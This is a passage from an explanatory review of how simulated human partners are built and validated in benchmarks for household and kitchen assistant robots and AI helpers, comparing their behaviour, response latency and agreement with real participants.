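The small model probably did better with people because it responded faster, which is the explanation *PARTNR* gives. If a robot takes ten seconds to decide, a person will already have fetched the cup, which would also explain why people left the slower robot so little to do. The simulated partner presumably waited while the robot chose an action, since a model 8.6 times as fast made almost no difference in the simulated tests. Alice also waits for as long as Bob's program needs to choose an action.

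In the main results of *Interactive Visual Gym*, every assistant in the cooking and household tasks has the same fixed delay. A second set of results uses each assistant's real delay, and the person keeps working until the answer comes. Walking a metre takes 1.2 seconds in the household tasks, so the person may be five metres away after a six-second wait.

With the fixed delay, Gemini 4 Argon finished 60.9% of kitchen tasks on time, the most of any assistant. With its real delay, it finished only 33.1%. Muse Glimmer, a weaker but faster model, rose from 40.7% with the fixed delay to 42.7% with its real one and took first place. A benchmark whose simulated person waits patiently can therefore rank the wrong assistant first, even if that person is realistic in every other way.

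### How researchers have checked newer simulated people

Researchers can check whether a simulated person behaves like real people, whether helpers score the same with it as with real people, and whether it responds to a helper as people do. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) focused on helpers' scores, while *COOPERA* also compared daily plans.

| Work | Real people | Likeness of behaviour | Agreement in helper scores | Response to a helper |
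|---|---|---|---|---|
| *COOPERA*, October 2025 | 6 in each comparison, 25 in each of two viewer studies | Daily plans | One helper | Not tested |
| *PACT*, May 2026 | No new participants | Relies on *COOPERA* | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | 3 | Not tested | Four assistants | Following instructions only |
| *Interactive Visual Gym*, November 2026 | 45 | Speech, mistakes and effects of personality | Order of three assistants | Accepting, rejecting and ignoring advice |

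### Whole days of simulated life

The simulated people in *COOPERA* run on Llama 3.1 8B, which is given a description of a person's job, habits and personality. For each hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., the model generates an activity, such as setting the table, and splits it into smaller tasks. The robot sees only the beginning of the activity and has to guess the rest.

To compare these plans with real ones, the team asked six people to describe their personalities and record what they intended to do over five days. The model then produced five days of plans from each description. A program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning gave 0.81 for people and their simulated counterparts, 0.52 for people and somebody else's counterpart, and 0.55 when the model had no description.

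The description clearly makes the plans more like those of the person it describes. But the program compared one paragraph covering all five days with another, after the team had removed the times of day, so it can't show whether the simulated person does things in a plausible order, let alone whether they search a kitchen as a person would. It would also help to know how similar one person's plans are from week to week, which would show how high the score could reasonably go.

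The team also ran two studies with 25 participants each. In one, participants saw a description of a simulated person and chose which of three records of behaviour belonged to that person. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In the other, participants matched descriptions to full days of behaviour and were right 71% of the time. These results show that the simulated people have recognisable characters, but a caricature would pass the same test and might even do better, since somebody who does yoga every morning is easier to recognise than a real person who often skips it.

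The robot helper scored about the same with simulated people as with real ones. The score combines precision and recall for the robot's guesses about the remaining tasks. With simulated people, it was between 0.34 and 0.51 across the four settings, which varied whether the people and homes changed from day to day. No score changed by more than about 0.02 when the team used the six people's recorded plans instead, or when six people took the model's place live.

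This agreement is closer than any in the Watch-And-Help trials, but the test was also easier to pass. A language model turned the recorded plans into household tasks, so only half of the behaviour came from people. In the live version, people typed their choices from a list of objects and movements the software had already selected. They didn't walk around the home or clear up after the robot. Apart from feedback at the end of each day, nothing they did in response to the robot could affect its score. The team tried only one helper with people, so the result doesn't show whether simulated people would rank several helpers correctly.

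### A person who always has the answer

*PACT* uses the same simulated people for a different purpose. Its robot can ask what the person wants before it acts. As evidence that the simulated people are realistic, the paper repeats the validation figures from *COOPERA* and adds no new human data.

Those figures don't measure how the simulated person answers questions, which is the behaviour that matters most here. When the robot asks, the simulated person replies from a hidden record of its true goal. The reply is always correct, and the robot replaces its own guess with it. A real person may answer "just the usual", change their mind a minute later, or not have decided yet.

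How much the robot gains by asking depends on the quality of the answers. The paper measures this with a score called clarification utility:

utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

Suppose a robot that never asks questions gives the right help 60% of the time, for a utility of 0.60. Another robot asks in 30% of steps, and only when it would otherwise have been wrong. If every answer is perfect, its accuracy rises to 90% and its utility is 0.90 ÷ (1 + 0.30), or about 0.69. If only half of the answers are useful, its accuracy is 75% and its utility is about 0.58, so it would have done better not to ask. Testing with a simulated person who always answers perfectly will therefore favour robots that ask too much.

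The formula also penalizes every question equally, though someone who has answered three questions while cooking may mind the fourth more than the first.

### A person who does as they are told

In Wang and colleagues' work, the helper has no body. It speaks to the person through smart glasses, and the person does the physical work. The researchers made 120 tasks, such as finding tools stored in another room or cleaning up a laboratory safely. For tasks with a blind user, they withheld all images from the model playing the person.

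That model is instructed to follow the assistant's guidance and not to act on its own intentions. It is almost the reverse of Alice, who can finish every kind of chore alone and never listens to anybody. The simulated person completed none of the tasks without an assistant and all of them with an ideal one.

This check is valuable because it shows that a failure comes from the assistant's advice and not from a simulated person who can't carry it out. In the household tasks of *Interactive Visual Gym*, which run in a version of VirtualHome, even the best assistants got only about 16% finished on time. No real people did these tasks, so some of the failures may come from the simulated person.

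Wang and colleagues then compared four language models with three real people in the person's role. Each worked with four assistants on the same 36 tasks. The table gives the number of tasks completed. Gemini 3.1 Pro is listed separately because it played the person in the main benchmark.

| Assistant | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With Fable 5.1, Muse 1.1 and GPT-5.6 | With three people |
|---|---|---|---|
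| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 | 13, 15, 13 | 15, 16, 15 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 | 9, 9, 8 | 10, 11, 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 8, 9, 11 | 8, 11, 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 8, 8, 5 | 8, 8, 7 |

Fable was the best assistant no matter who played the person, and Gemini was the worst or tied for worst. GPT-5.6 did better than Muse when Gemini played the person, but Muse did slightly better on average with real people. As with Alice, the simulated person can separate helpers that perform very differently, but not those that perform similarly.

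For the Fable assistant, the researchers also checked whether the same tasks succeeded with Gemini as with a real person. Gemini and a real person had the same outcome on 84.3% of tasks on average, and two real people on 85.2%. If their successes were independent, Gemini and a person would still have agreed on about 52% of tasks, given how often each succeeded. The agreement is therefore well above chance, and about as high as one could hope for. Agreement between people is also a better standard than a non-significant difference, because it shows how much disagreement is normal.

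The table also gives some evidence against circularity, the concern that an assistant might benefit when the same model plays the person. Only GPT-5.6 did better with itself than with every other model, and the difference was one task.

Wang and colleagues point out that their comparison, which included only three people, is not a statistical test of equivalence. It is also limited to people who carry out instructions, whereas people in their own homes may ignore advice, argue with it, or already know where things are.

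### How people take advice

Only *Interactive Visual Gym* directly compared how real and simulated people respond to help they are free to reject. It scored how closely the behaviour of the 45 participants in its cooking trial matched that of simulated users.

The personas worked well in several respects. The score was 0.98 for requesting guidance and 0.82 for ignoring interruptions, which should both depend on how much interruption a person tolerates. It was 0.88 for disagreeing with the assistant and 0.77 for accepting its suggestions, which should both depend on trust. Participants also made the kinds of mistakes that the simulator schedules, such as leaving out a step or assembling a dish in the wrong order.

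Skill matched less well, scoring 0.56 for its effect on task success. Multitasking scored 0, possibly because fast and slow participants hardly differed in it.

The largest failure was in conversation. Simulated users wrote messages of about the right length (a score of 0.89), but they scored only 0.05 for how often they spoke, because they talked to the assistant far more than people did. The team suggests that this happens because the program prompts the model so often to decide whether to speak. Responsiveness also scored 0.05.

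This error is likely to make assistants that depend on being told things look better than they are. A helper trained with these simulated users may wait for explanations that real people don't give.

Still, the benchmark's scores for interaction quality agreed with participants' preferences in 78.5% of comparisons between two assistants. People disagree about which assistant they like, so no single ranking could have matched every preference. But the comparisons covered only three assistants, and all of this evidence comes from the kitchen simulator. The household version has the same kind of simulated user but includes no comparison with people.

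### Fixed sequences of actions

Some researchers instead use a simulated person simpler than Alice. *Assistance Without Interruption* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) introduced NIABench, in which the simulated person follows a fixed list of actions, such as finding a tomato, taking it to the sink, washing it, carrying it to the counter, fetching a knife and cutting the tomato. The robot has to choose a useful action and the right moment for it, such as bringing the knife to the counter before the person needs it.

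A language model drafted the lists for 2,000 training episodes, and three trained researchers checked them and marked the best robot action and its timing. In 75% of the episodes there is one good opportunity to help, in 20% there are two, and in 5% there are none, so the robot also has to learn when to leave the person alone. The seven test tasks are scored partly by how many steps the robot saves the person.

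A fixed list has advantages. Every robot faces the same simulated person, so a difference in scores can't come from the person searching the rooms in a different order. Running the list takes no planning and no calls to a language model. Because the goal and the best action are known in advance, researchers can check each decision separately instead of waiting to see whether the whole chore succeeds.

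This is enough to test whether a robot recognises that somebody washing a tomato will soon need a knife. It is much less suitable for testing whether the robot's help is unobtrusive, the quality Zhang and colleagues care about most. They treat the person's plan as fixed, so the simulated person will go on to the next action even if a real one would have stepped back from the counter to let the robot through.
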